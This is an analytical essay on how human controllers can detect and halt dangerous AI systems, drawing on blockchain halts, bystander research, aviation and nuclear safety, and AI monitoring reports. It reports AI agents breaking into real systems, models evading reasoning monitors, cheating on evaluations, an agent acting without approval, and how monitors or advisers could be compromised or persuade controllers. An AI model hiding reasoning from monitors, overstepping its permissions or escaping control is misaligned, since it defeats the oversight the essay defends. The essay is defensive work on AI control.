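Blockchains provide some of the best evidence on shutdowns that need many independent organisations to agree. A blockchain is a shared ledger, usually of money, run by many separate operators called validators. Normally, no single validator can stop it.

On 6 October 2022, an attacker forged a proof in the software that moved assets between two parts of BNB Chain, and created 2 million new coins worth nearly $570 million. The organisation behind the affected chain had to contact the validators one by one to halt it. BNB Chain (2022) apologised the next day, explaining that the halt was delayed because the 26 active validators were in different time zones. A later account, BNB Chain's *BNB Beacon Chain*, states that the coordinated response took about five hours and that over $100 million was never recovered. By those figures, the halt and partners' efforts on other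 chains kept up to $470 million from the attacker.

Critics took the halt as evidence that the network was not really decentralised and that Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange that had launched it, was in control. BNB Chain replied that Binance was only a sponsor and that the validators had volunteered. Both sides had a point. Central control would not have required five hours of telephoning, but the validators all eventually did what one organisation asked.

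The operators of another blockchain, Sui, made a narrower stop on 22 May 2025. A thief had exploited an error in the code of Cetus, an exchange that ran on Sui. Cetus traced the error to a faulty overflow check, which let the thief claim a huge deposit after paying in almost nothing. The thief took about $223 million before Cetus paused trading. According to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*, validators quickly changed a settings file so that their machines would reject transactions from the thief's addresses. This froze $160 million, but about $60 million had already gone. Everyone else could still use Sui. It had 114 validators a few days later, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Questionable decentralization Sui network freezes 220 million from hack*.

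The validators had not held a formal vote, and critics complained of censorship. The critics also doubted that validators could comfortably refuse a suggestion from the Sui Foundation, the organisation that supports the network. The foundation told Blockworks that it could neither block transactions nor control validators. When Cetus later asked to recover the frozen money, the foundation organised a vote open for up to seven days and left out its own stake. Validators holding 90.9 percent of the stake approved, according to Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). The freeze was quick, informal and reversible, while moving the money required a vote. AI controllers could divide their decisions in the same way.

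These two cases fit a wider pattern. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 emergency interventions with verified timing. Fixed groups of key-holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain the problem. Appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and decisions that needed a general vote took days or weeks. Key-holders succeeded in 38 percent of cases and councils in 54 percent, but there were only nine council cases, and key-holders may have faced faster attacks.

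Elem and Talmon found that somebody used an emergency measure in 130 of the 601 thefts where one could have applied, or 22 percent. But those 130 cases involved $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion at stake. People seem to intervene much more reliably when the loss is enormous, though large projects are also more likely to have built an emergency stop and to have someone watching.

Even a response within half an hour can come too late. In four of seven bridge thefts with known timing, the money left within an hour of the change in permissions that made the theft possible, according to *Lessons Not Learned* (2026). The paper proposes limiting how much can leave at once. If a bridge releases at most $10 million immediately and another $10 million an hour, thieves can take at most $60 million if a group needs five hours to stop it. In the paper's model, such limits combined with an emergency stop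 cut total losses from $3.52 billion to $123 million.

Everybody, including the validators, could see the theft on the public ledger, and nobody disputed that the money was stolen. Controllers of an AI system may not have evidence that clear.

### Why people hold back

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom. One of the voices, which was a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. That fell to 62 percent among students who believed one other person was listening, and to 31 percent among those who believed four others were. This is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could.

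Judging by these figures, extra witnesses barely helped. If five people each act independently with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, about the same as for a lone witness. The effect on a voting rule is far worse. If a stop requires three of the five to act, it happens only 18 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent if each person felt solely responsible.

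Students on an intercom differ from trained controllers, and real bystanders often do better than the students did. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one person intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Those bystanders could see what the others were doing. Controllers who vote in secret on separate networks, to avoid copying one another's mistakes, are more like the students because neither group can see what the others are doing.

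People also become less vigilant when danger is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images of luggage. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did. People who have seen many harmless alarms can also assume that a dangerous one has the same harmless cause. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensation problem. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

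Automation can make people even less likely to stop a dangerous system when they should. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, they responded correctly 59 percent of the time, although the instruments showed what was wrong. Students with the same instruments and no computer responded correctly 97 percent of the time. An AI monitor that is usually right could have the same effect on controllers, who might stop looking at the evidence themselves.

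Fear of blame distorts the decision whether to stop a system, even when someone has noticed the danger. The person who orders a false stop is easy to identify, whereas a missed stop may do no harm, and if it does, many people share the responsibility. If a missed stop would hurt a controller's career only twice as much as a false one, the controller would wait until the probability of danger passed 33 percent, far above the public's 1 percent threshold in the earlier example.

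The survey of pilots offers only weak support for blame as an explanation. Only 3 to 7 percent said their company reprimanded crews for going around, while nearly half said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots who landed rated the influence of commercial pressure slightly higher than those who went around, at 1.6 out of 4 compared with 1.4. But comparing pilots with one another can't reveal pressure they all feel equally. An AI developer's staff may feel more commercial pressure than pilots do, since a go-around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while withdrawing a leading model costs far more.

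### Testing the remedies

**Named duty officers.** Giving one person the job of deciding removes doubt about who should act, which is probably part of the reason blockchain key-holders respond faster than a whole community. But every pilot who landed from an unstable approach was trained, on duty and personally responsible, so naming someone does little if that person doesn't see the danger. A colleague who speaks up may help more. Among pilots who went around, 56 percent recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. Some of this gap could arise because worse approaches draw more comment, but the gap still fits the Flight Safety Foundation's view that either pilot must be able to call for a go-around.

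The duty officer also has to answer people who raise an alarm. In 2013 passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm at Holland Park station. The alarm worked, but nobody told them, and the doors stayed shut. About 13 of them climbed out onto the track. An engineer who reports a dangerous AI system and hears nothing might likewise try to stop it alone, and perhaps do more damage.

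**Protecting people who stop a system in good faith** can't be sufficient, because pilots already have most of this protection and still rarely go around. It may matter more where stopping is expensive. The protection has to cover mistaken stops to work, because a controller who waits to be sure will often act late. A company could promise this protection in its contracts, then show that it means it by thanking the first person who halts a service over a false alarm.

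The go-around rule is a trigger fixed in advance, and crews ignore it 97 percent of the time. Many pilots consider the criteria unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis therefore propose revising them, so that crews go around less often for approaches with very little risk. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. A couple of airlines told them privately that their compliance was close to 100 percent. If that is accurate, the low rate elsewhere is due more to management than to human nature.

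They are most hopeful about automatic cockpit alerts, which leave less to the pilot's judgement. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested a digital assistant with airline pilots in a simulator and found that it improved compliance with the go-around rule. Pilots in a simulator know that someone is watching them, so the gain could be smaller on everyday flights. The result is also in some tension with the cockpit experiment, where people came to depend on prompts. An alert is most useful when controllers treat it as a reason to stop but stay just as vigilant without one.

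Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train walked back at least three quarters of a mile and laid small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to assume there was danger. Drivers had good reason to believe the warning because someone had gone to considerable trouble to place it. The trigger that tells controllers to shut down an AI system should be similarly rare and deliberate, or they will learn to explain it away.

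Drills make people quicker and can show whether they would act at all. After the Boston transit authority's campaign about stop buttons, somebody stopped the escalator within about two minutes of the second accident, according to Perez. Drills can also counter the tendency to miss things that rarely appear, which Wolfe and colleagues found. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons so that screeners see weapons more often, and a monitoring team could similarly add staged evidence of misbehaviour to its logs.

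A few successful drills prove very little, however. A group that would miss half of all real dangers would still pass four drills in a row about 6 percent of the time. Four passes out of four therefore rule out only miss rates above 53 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Twelve straight passes lower this limit to 22 percent, and 52 lower it to 6 percent, so a group that practises once a year would need decades to collect enough evidence that it works. These limits apply to real emergencies only if the drills are just as confusing and the controllers can't tell the difference.

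### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any amount of practice could make some systems safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. In such a system, Perrow argued, small failures will eventually combine into a large one that the operators do not understand in time. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, however competent the staff.

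He also thought that these systems make contradictory demands on the people who run them, which an organisation can't easily meet at the same time. Because the systems are complex, they need people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, but their tight coupling leaves no time for that, so they also need central control and drilled responses.

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. They reported in 1987 that a carrier has a strict hierarchy, but that when things get busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and must do so if something is wrong. The navy doesn't punish a sailor who turns out to be mistaken. Similar research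 covered air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and all three became known as high-reliability organisations.

Aircraft carriers show that a rule letting anyone stop operations can work in dangerous, fast-moving conditions. But their crews launch and recover aircraft repeatedly, see the result within seconds, and agree on what counts as an accident. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so it is hard to tell how many others did the same things and failed.

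Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons, which seemed to be a success because none had ever detonated by accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found many near misses, some of them caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

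Sagan later argued that adding guards can reduce security. Guards may share a common-cause failure, and each may take less care because they count on the others. If one guard catches 90 percent of intruders, two equally careful and independent guards should catch 99 percent. If each relaxes and catches only 60 percent, together they catch 84 percent, which is worse than one careful guard alone. Two equally careful guards do better than that one guard only if each catches more than about 68 percent. To keep controllers from relying on each other in this way, a group could give each controller some evidence that only they check, and record how each one votes in drills.

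AI agents fit Perrow's description well, since they interact through shared tools and can act faster than people can confer. Perez concludes that the law should treat their failures as normal. The evidence from carriers doesn't refute this, but it suggests which controllers have a reasonable chance of stopping a failure early. The closest match is the on-call staff of cloud companies and AI developers, who deal with outages and intrusions all the time, can shut down their own machines, and soon learn whether they were right. But most of this practice involves faults that aren't concealed. In the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, such a team stopped AI agents it had never encountered before, while OpenAI's own staff overlooked weeks of warnings.

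Missile crews and the officers who guard the internet's root key are a less reassuring comparison. They rehearse a fixed procedure many times but almost never face a real decision. This prepares them well to carry out an order but poorly to judge whether a system is dangerous.

A cabinet secretary with emergency powers, a committee drawn from rival companies or an international body with an off-switch might never face a real case, and the people in these roles would change before they had held enough drills to measure their reliability. They could gain some practice by taking part in ordinary stops, such as withdrawing a model for repairs or pausing one feature after a minor fault. If that is impractical, it would be safer to let the staff who stop systems every week make the first, temporary stop, and have the senior decision-makers decide how long it lasts.

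## Which parts of the work seem to need human-level AI?

On-call staff can end a program or revoke a key without any help from AI. Knowing when to do so may be harder, because AI companies now keep far more records of their models' behaviour than their staff could ever read. This is the start of an argument that controllers cannot manage without AI about as capable as the systems they oversee:

1. The evidence that a system is dangerous may be too large, too fast or too technical for people to judge in time.
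2. Only a tool about as capable as the system could judge the evidence for them.
3. That tool may share the system's fault, the system may have tampered with it, or it may be one of the systems that has to stop.
4. The controllers would therefore depend on something they may have to halt.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to this argument. The version in force since July sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. The company warns that beyond this threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might also be good at deceiving people. It recommends that all developers then examine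 the possibility that AI has manipulated much of the key evidence, but it does not promise to do so alone. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what current models had done.

The conclusion follows only if all three steps hold for the same task. For example, controllers who need AI to search their records may not need it to settle an argument.

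### Searching the records

The first step holds for some kinds of detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' cyber skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put the models online. Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models read and wrote, and found three of the incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts from models that had been online. The company came across these in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident in them.

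Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. A team that read a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 0.4 percent chance of finding any of the incidents, assuming each had left one transcript.

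But people could have caught the underlying mistake without reading any transcripts, by testing whether the supposedly sealed environment could reach the internet. The first scan looked for patterns that conventional software can find, and it removed 98 percent of the material before Claude reviewed the rest. A capable AI search missed the fourth incident, which came to light because the company was preparing records for outsiders. OpenAI had weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, so a better reader of logs would have helped only if somebody had acted on what it found.

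The second step is weaker than it looks, because a monitor can often catch a system more capable than itself, since reading an account of how someone cheated is easier than devising the cheat. A system can also be dangerous without being very capable. Critch and Krueger argue that AI could threaten humanity without ever reaching human level. Engineers may be able to judge such a system by themselves.

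METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives an example of AI monitoring that worked. METR used AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, found many cases of cheating, and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Only OpenAI could provide those answers, however good METR's monitor was.

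Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are becoming less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic, where Lindsey works, now runs monitors that use models' internal activity. These can detect things a model never writes down, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

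METR was also cautious about Anthropic's existing checks. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

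If the risk is low mainly because models lack certain abilities, it may rise as they improve. Anthropic's policy allows developers to rely heavily on such limits at first, but Anthropic expects them to need other evidence later, including monitoring. So the second step is likely to become more accurate over time, at least for systems that hide what they are doing.

### When the monitor shares the fault

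Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document that METR reviewed, also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review is useful as one check among several, since a model can compare every claim in a long report with the evidence given for it. But two models from the same developer may have learned the same fault from the same training, so the reviewer could miss the problem it is supposed to find.

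Suppose a strong monitor normally catches 95 percent of dangerous behaviour, but there is a 10 percent chance that whatever makes the system dangerous also prevents the monitor from detecting it. The monitor then misses 14.5 percent overall. Adding a second copy reduces this only to 10.2 percent, because whatever prevents detection by one copy also prevents it by the other. Adding a weaker monitor from another developer, one that catches 70 percent and makes unrelated mistakes, reduces it to 4.4 percent. Even if that monitor caught 30 percent, it would do slightly better than the second copy. Any extra monitor will also add false alarms, so the controllers would still need a rule for how many monitors must agree.

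These figures support the view that controllers should use only weaker or independently built tools. A weaker tool is easier to test and less able to deceive people, although it may miss more as the systems it watches improve. An independently built tool can be as capable as the system it watches, but it may not be very independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes rent machines from the same cloud companies. A rival that owns the tool may also profit from a false alarm.

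Hugging Face was able to switch to an independent tool in July only because a capable model with downloadable weights was available. The developer's own models may be the best at finding certain problems, so a strict ban on using them would go too far. It makes more sense to use them alongside an independent monitor and to investigate whenever the two disagree.

### Working out what went wrong

Finding out why a system misbehaved usually takes more skill than noticing that it did. A language model holds information internally as long lists of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate them. Two copies of a model are trained together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation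 from that description alone. A close match suggests that the description captured most of the information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used this method to find cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it.

People could not have done this by studying the numbers, so the first two steps of the argument seem to hold here. The third may too, since both halves of the tool begin as copies of the model under investigation. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding activations accurately but does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. In their tests on a model that researchers had deliberately given bad aims, AI agents with the translation tool were better at investigating the model than agents without the tool.

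Even with good tools and access, evaluators may remain uncertain about the diagnosis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot try to interpret it better. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. More people could then examine it, with or without AI.

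Controllers can often stop a system before they understand it. Hugging Face, for example, shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. Controllers need a fuller diagnosis to decide whether the system can run again, but by then they may have days or weeks to compare several tools. They are still under time pressure, because each day of investigation is another day without the service.

Stopping a model may also take away the investigators' best tool. If Anthropic had to withdraw every Claude model, it could no longer use Claude in the ordinary way to review 9.2 million transcripts. It would have to use another company's model or run a copy of Claude on isolated machines. The translation method also requires running copies of the halted model. Controllers should therefore decide in advance whether investigators may run copies, who would supervise the investigators, and what the copies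 could connect to.

### Settling a disagreement

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and Ben thinks the chance is 60 percent. They have seen different evidence and have an hour to talk. In principle, they need to exchange surprisingly little information to agree. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Scott Aaronson, 2005) proves that two idealised reasoners can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other after exchanging about 1/ε² bits (answers to yes-or-no questions), however much evidence each of them holds.

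Ana and Ben can take turns announcing their estimates, each learning something from the other's announcement. For a perfect reasoner, a revision of size ε raises the average square of the estimate by ε². The square of a probability cannot exceed 1, so they can make only about 1/ε² such revisions. They would need on the order of 100 bits to agree within 10 percentage points. Agreeing within one point, which could matter if their threshold for stopping is 1 percent, would take about 10,000 bits, or roughly 200 words of ordinary text.

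Real committees talk for much longer and still disagree. Aaronson's reasoners are honest and have the same prior, so they would give the same probabilities if they had seen the same evidence. Ana may have spent ten years investigating break-ins while Ben spent them building products, so the same log could look sinister to her and routine to him. Ben may also understate his worry because a shutdown would hurt his employer. Nobody can do the necessary calculations either. Aaronson gave a procedure for reasoners with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, which is a million for agreement within 10 points.

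So the main obstacle is seldom the amount of information people can exchange, and an assistant that only passed on more of it might not help. A more useful assistant could ask Ana and Ben which piece of evidence would change their minds, then look for it in the logs. It could also find that they agree about the danger but disagree about how much harm stopping the system would do. Critch and Krueger list AI-assisted deliberation and methods for moderating disagreements about facts among their research directions, but warn that the same techniques could be used to manipulate people.

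An assistant might mislead a committee just by being agreeable. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a 2026 research agenda for chatbots with several personas, describes evidence that flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50 percent more than other people do, and that users trust and prefer these chatbots. If Ana and Ben each consulted one in private, both might return more certain of their own opinions. If the whole committee used one chatbot with a slight bias, its members might agree on a conclusion that none of them would have reached by studying the evidence.

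The controllers don't all have to agree to act, though. A three-of-seven rule lets three of them stop a system even if the other four think it is safe. Human-level AI could improve their judgement and save them time, but a group with a voting rule and a deadline can reach a decision without it.

### How persuasive is an AI adviser?

If controllers ask an AI for advice, they may find the advice hard to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved the ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The figure for AI is an average from the first two experiments.

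| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

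Much of AI's advantage came from the volume of its arguments. It sent an average of 294 words within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI only tied with the coached debaters. These limits cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

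None of these experiments tested shutdown controllers, who would judge a question in their own field and could check the evidence with colleagues. They would also be responsible for the result, unlike someone answering a survey about politics. But expertise may not protect them much. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more.

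A small effect on each controller could have a large effect on the group's decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad adviser lowers each of seven controllers' chance of voting to stop a dangerous system from 80 to 66 percent. A four-vote rule would then miss 18 percent of real dangers instead of 3.3 percent. Adding more controllers would be a poor remedy if they used the same adviser as the first seven.

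The effect on political attitudes faded from 12.9 to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Controllers who vote ten minutes after talking with an AI would vote before the effect faded, so they should be most careful about long private conversations with an AI just before a vote.

Controllers could ask for a short written brief instead, send everyone the same copy, and have different people check each claim. This gives up much of the assistant's speed, but speed is also much of why it is so persuasive. Warnings can help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants in total, in which a short warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade people made participants less susceptible. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes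 a stronger warning, in which participants learned that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and read its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested, while a simple label did little.

Controllers should be able to read their assistant's instructions, but those instructions would not reveal an aim the model picked up in training without its developer's knowledge.

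### Finding copies and replacing the work

Tracing copies of a system on its developer's own machines mostly requires keeping records. OpenAI's first count missed a little-used saved version, and Anthropic's first search left out some of the transcripts it needed. Both companies had very capable AI at the time, but a complete list of what was running, and where, would probably have helped them more than a cleverer search.

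Copies that have escaped to other people's machines are a harder problem, especially if they can multiply. If their number doubles every day and searchers remove some at the end of each day, the searchers must remove more than half each time for the number to fall. If it doubles every six hours, there will be 16 times as many copies after a day, and the searchers must remove more than 15 of every 16. People reading logs by hand could not keep up for long. The search would have to be automated, and if each copy disguised itself differently, it might well need human-level AI.

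Even then, the searchers would need permission to look. A cloud company may refuse to let an outside agent inspect its customers' machines, however good the agent is, especially if it might have the same flaw as the escaped system. Each company could instead run its own search tool and report only what it found. The tools would come from different developers, and none would need the authority to decide whether the original system should stop.

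If a halted system was doing the job of skilled people, replacing its work may require human-level ability. This makes it harder to stop the system even when everyone can see the danger. In the earlier example, a missed stop did 99 times as much harm as a false one, so controllers should act when the probability of danger passed 1 percent. If nobody can take over the system's work, a false stop might do ten times as much harm as before. The threshold would then rise to about 9 percent, and controllers could reasonably tolerate more danger before acting.

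Critch and Krueger list human enfeeblement among the social conditions that could lead to disaster. For example, a hospital that no longer employs anyone who can schedule operations cannot go back to doing it by hand on the day its AI agent stops. It could switch to another developer's model if it had tested the replacement and the two models did not share a fault. The hospital would then depend on capable AI, but not on the system that had to stop, so the third step of the argument would fail. The replacement could also be good at scheduling without having any role in deciding whether the original was dangerous.

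### Acting without the assistant

Perez would keep some way of stopping AI that does not depend on AI at all, in case the other safeguards fail. People could still use AI to search records or prepare briefs, as long as they can give a stop order and carry it out when the assistant is unavailable or they no longer trust it. The drawback is that they may then have to act on less evidence than the assistant could have given them, so they will make more false stops.

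One way to combine the two is to let an assistant's alarm count as a reason to stop, but never let its reassurance cancel a stop. Someone who compromised the assistant could then cause false stops but could not block a real one. They could also suppress its alarms, but this would prevent a stop only if nobody else noticed the danger. Suppose the controllers would catch 60 percent of dangers on their own, and the assistant independently catches 80 percent. Together they catch 92 percent, and if the assistant fails, the controllers still catch 60 percent. But people tend to become less vigilant when a computer usually prompts them. If relying on the assistant reduced the controllers' own rate to 30 percent, the combination would still catch 86 percent, so the decline might go unnoticed. If the assistant then failed, the controllers would catch only half as many dangers as they did before they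 had it.

Controllers can measure this loss of skill by switching the assistant off without warning in some of their drills and comparing the results with those from before they had it. If they do much worse, they have become dependent on it, even if their written procedures allow them to act without it.

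## What can people do with rules and simple machines alone?

Controllers who work without an AI assistant are usually slower, and the acceptable delay depends on how fast the system does harm. Before an emergency, they can draw up a time budget by estimating how long they would need to detect a problem, verify it, convene, decide, carry out the order and confirm the halt. They then compare the total with the time the system would need to do serious damage.

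The table gives illustrative figures, in minutes, for a group that improvises and for one that has an automatic alarm, two duty officers and a written order.

| Step | Improvised | Prepared | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 | 2 | Software raises an alarm at a fixed limit |
| Verification | 40 | 10 | The officers know which records to check |
| Convening | 60 | 3 | Both officers are on call |
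| Decision | 45 | 5 | They already have authority to order a pause |
| Execution | 30 | 5 | The written order lists what each technician must do |
| Confirmation | 15 | 5 | A checklist says how to test that the system has halted |
| **Total** | **210** | **30** | |

The improvised response is fast enough to stop a harm that takes four hours, but it would come too late if convening took two hours instead of one. The prepared response is fast enough even for a harm that takes one hour. Neither is fast enough for a harm that takes ten minutes, which requires either an automatic stop or a system that works more slowly.

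A recent incident at Meta fell between these cases. According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view. A 30-minute response would have prevented most of this exposure, but a 210-minute response would have come too late to prevent any of it.

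A time budget also shows where preparation would help most. OpenAI dates its agents' first attacks on its own infrastructure to 9 July, ten days before its alert. At Hugging Face, the agents went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several server clusters in less than 13 hours. Saving 40 minutes on the decision would have made no difference. Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner, but *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing AI misbehaviour, reports that the company's security software recognised the first signals as an attack and then failed to rank the alert as critical or page the on-call team. A fixed rule can determine which alerts page the team without using AI.

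### How fast can people respond?

According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, a plant's safety systems should start automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. European regulators allow plants to rely on operators for faster responses only if the plant can justify it and the operators regularly practise the procedure in a full simulator. By this standard, giving controllers ten minutes to verify an AI alarm is optimistic unless they have practised on similar faults.

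Responses also get slower over time. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) examines a rule of thumb that automatic safety equipment should respond in less than half the time available. The margin allows for sticking valves and fouled sensors, and is enough for equipment that slows by about 7 percent a year for ten years. Groups slow down too, as phone numbers change and experienced staff leave. Under the same rule, the prepared group should rely on its response only for harms that take more than an hour to develop, or more than seven hours for the improvising group.

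HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. At that rate, if two duty officers fail independently, a pause that either can order will fail 1 percent of the time, and a pause that requires both will fail 19 percent of the time.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts alarms that guard against major accidents in a separate class, with extra documentation, training and testing. Alarms about dangerous AI systems should be treated the same way, and should not go to the same inbox as routine IT reports.

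### Fixed triggers and limits

The time people have to stop a system is the amount of damage they can accept divided by the rate at which the system causes it. If a company can cope with losing 1,000 customer records and a faulty agent deletes 100 a minute, the company has ten minutes. Conventional software that limits the agent to ten deletions a minute would extend that to 100 minutes. An alarm set at 20 deletions in two minutes would then start the prepared response, which would stop the agent after it had deleted about 300 records.

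The limit may interfere very little with normal work. If the agent normally performs 5,000 actions in 50 minutes, and 100 of them are deletions, it deletes two records a minute and the limit never slows it down. Deliberately deleting 5,000 old records would take more than eight hours instead of 50 minutes, but a person could raise the limit for that job. Limits are a much bigger problem when speed is the reason for using the agent. An agent that defends a network may have to block an intruder within seconds. A company that slows its agents may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

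*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design that uses simple limits to secure agents that manage cloud software. Each agent has a budget for tool calls, spending and the number of changes it can make in a given period. A circuit breaker hands the problem to a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, keeps asking for forbidden actions, or makes a change that does not help with the fault it was trying to fix. On live systems, agents can read freely but need a person's approval for each change, and they cannot delete anything. An approval covers one exact action and then expires, so an agent cannot reuse it.

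Limiting each agent separately does not cap what a growing number of them can do together. Two hundred agents that can each delete ten records a minute can together delete 2,000 a minute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends capping how many sub-agents can run at once on a platform, how often they can call other services and how much computing they can use. When the agent in charge shuts down, it should tell its sub-agents to do the same. Each sub-agent should also have a time limit, in case that message never arrives.

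Fixed triggers speed up the decision to act as well as detection. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disputes about where a threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, can block coordinated action. AI developers publish different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has reached one. With a fixed trigger such as 20 deletions in two minutes, people can argue about the right limit before an emergency and easily tell when an agent has exceeded it.

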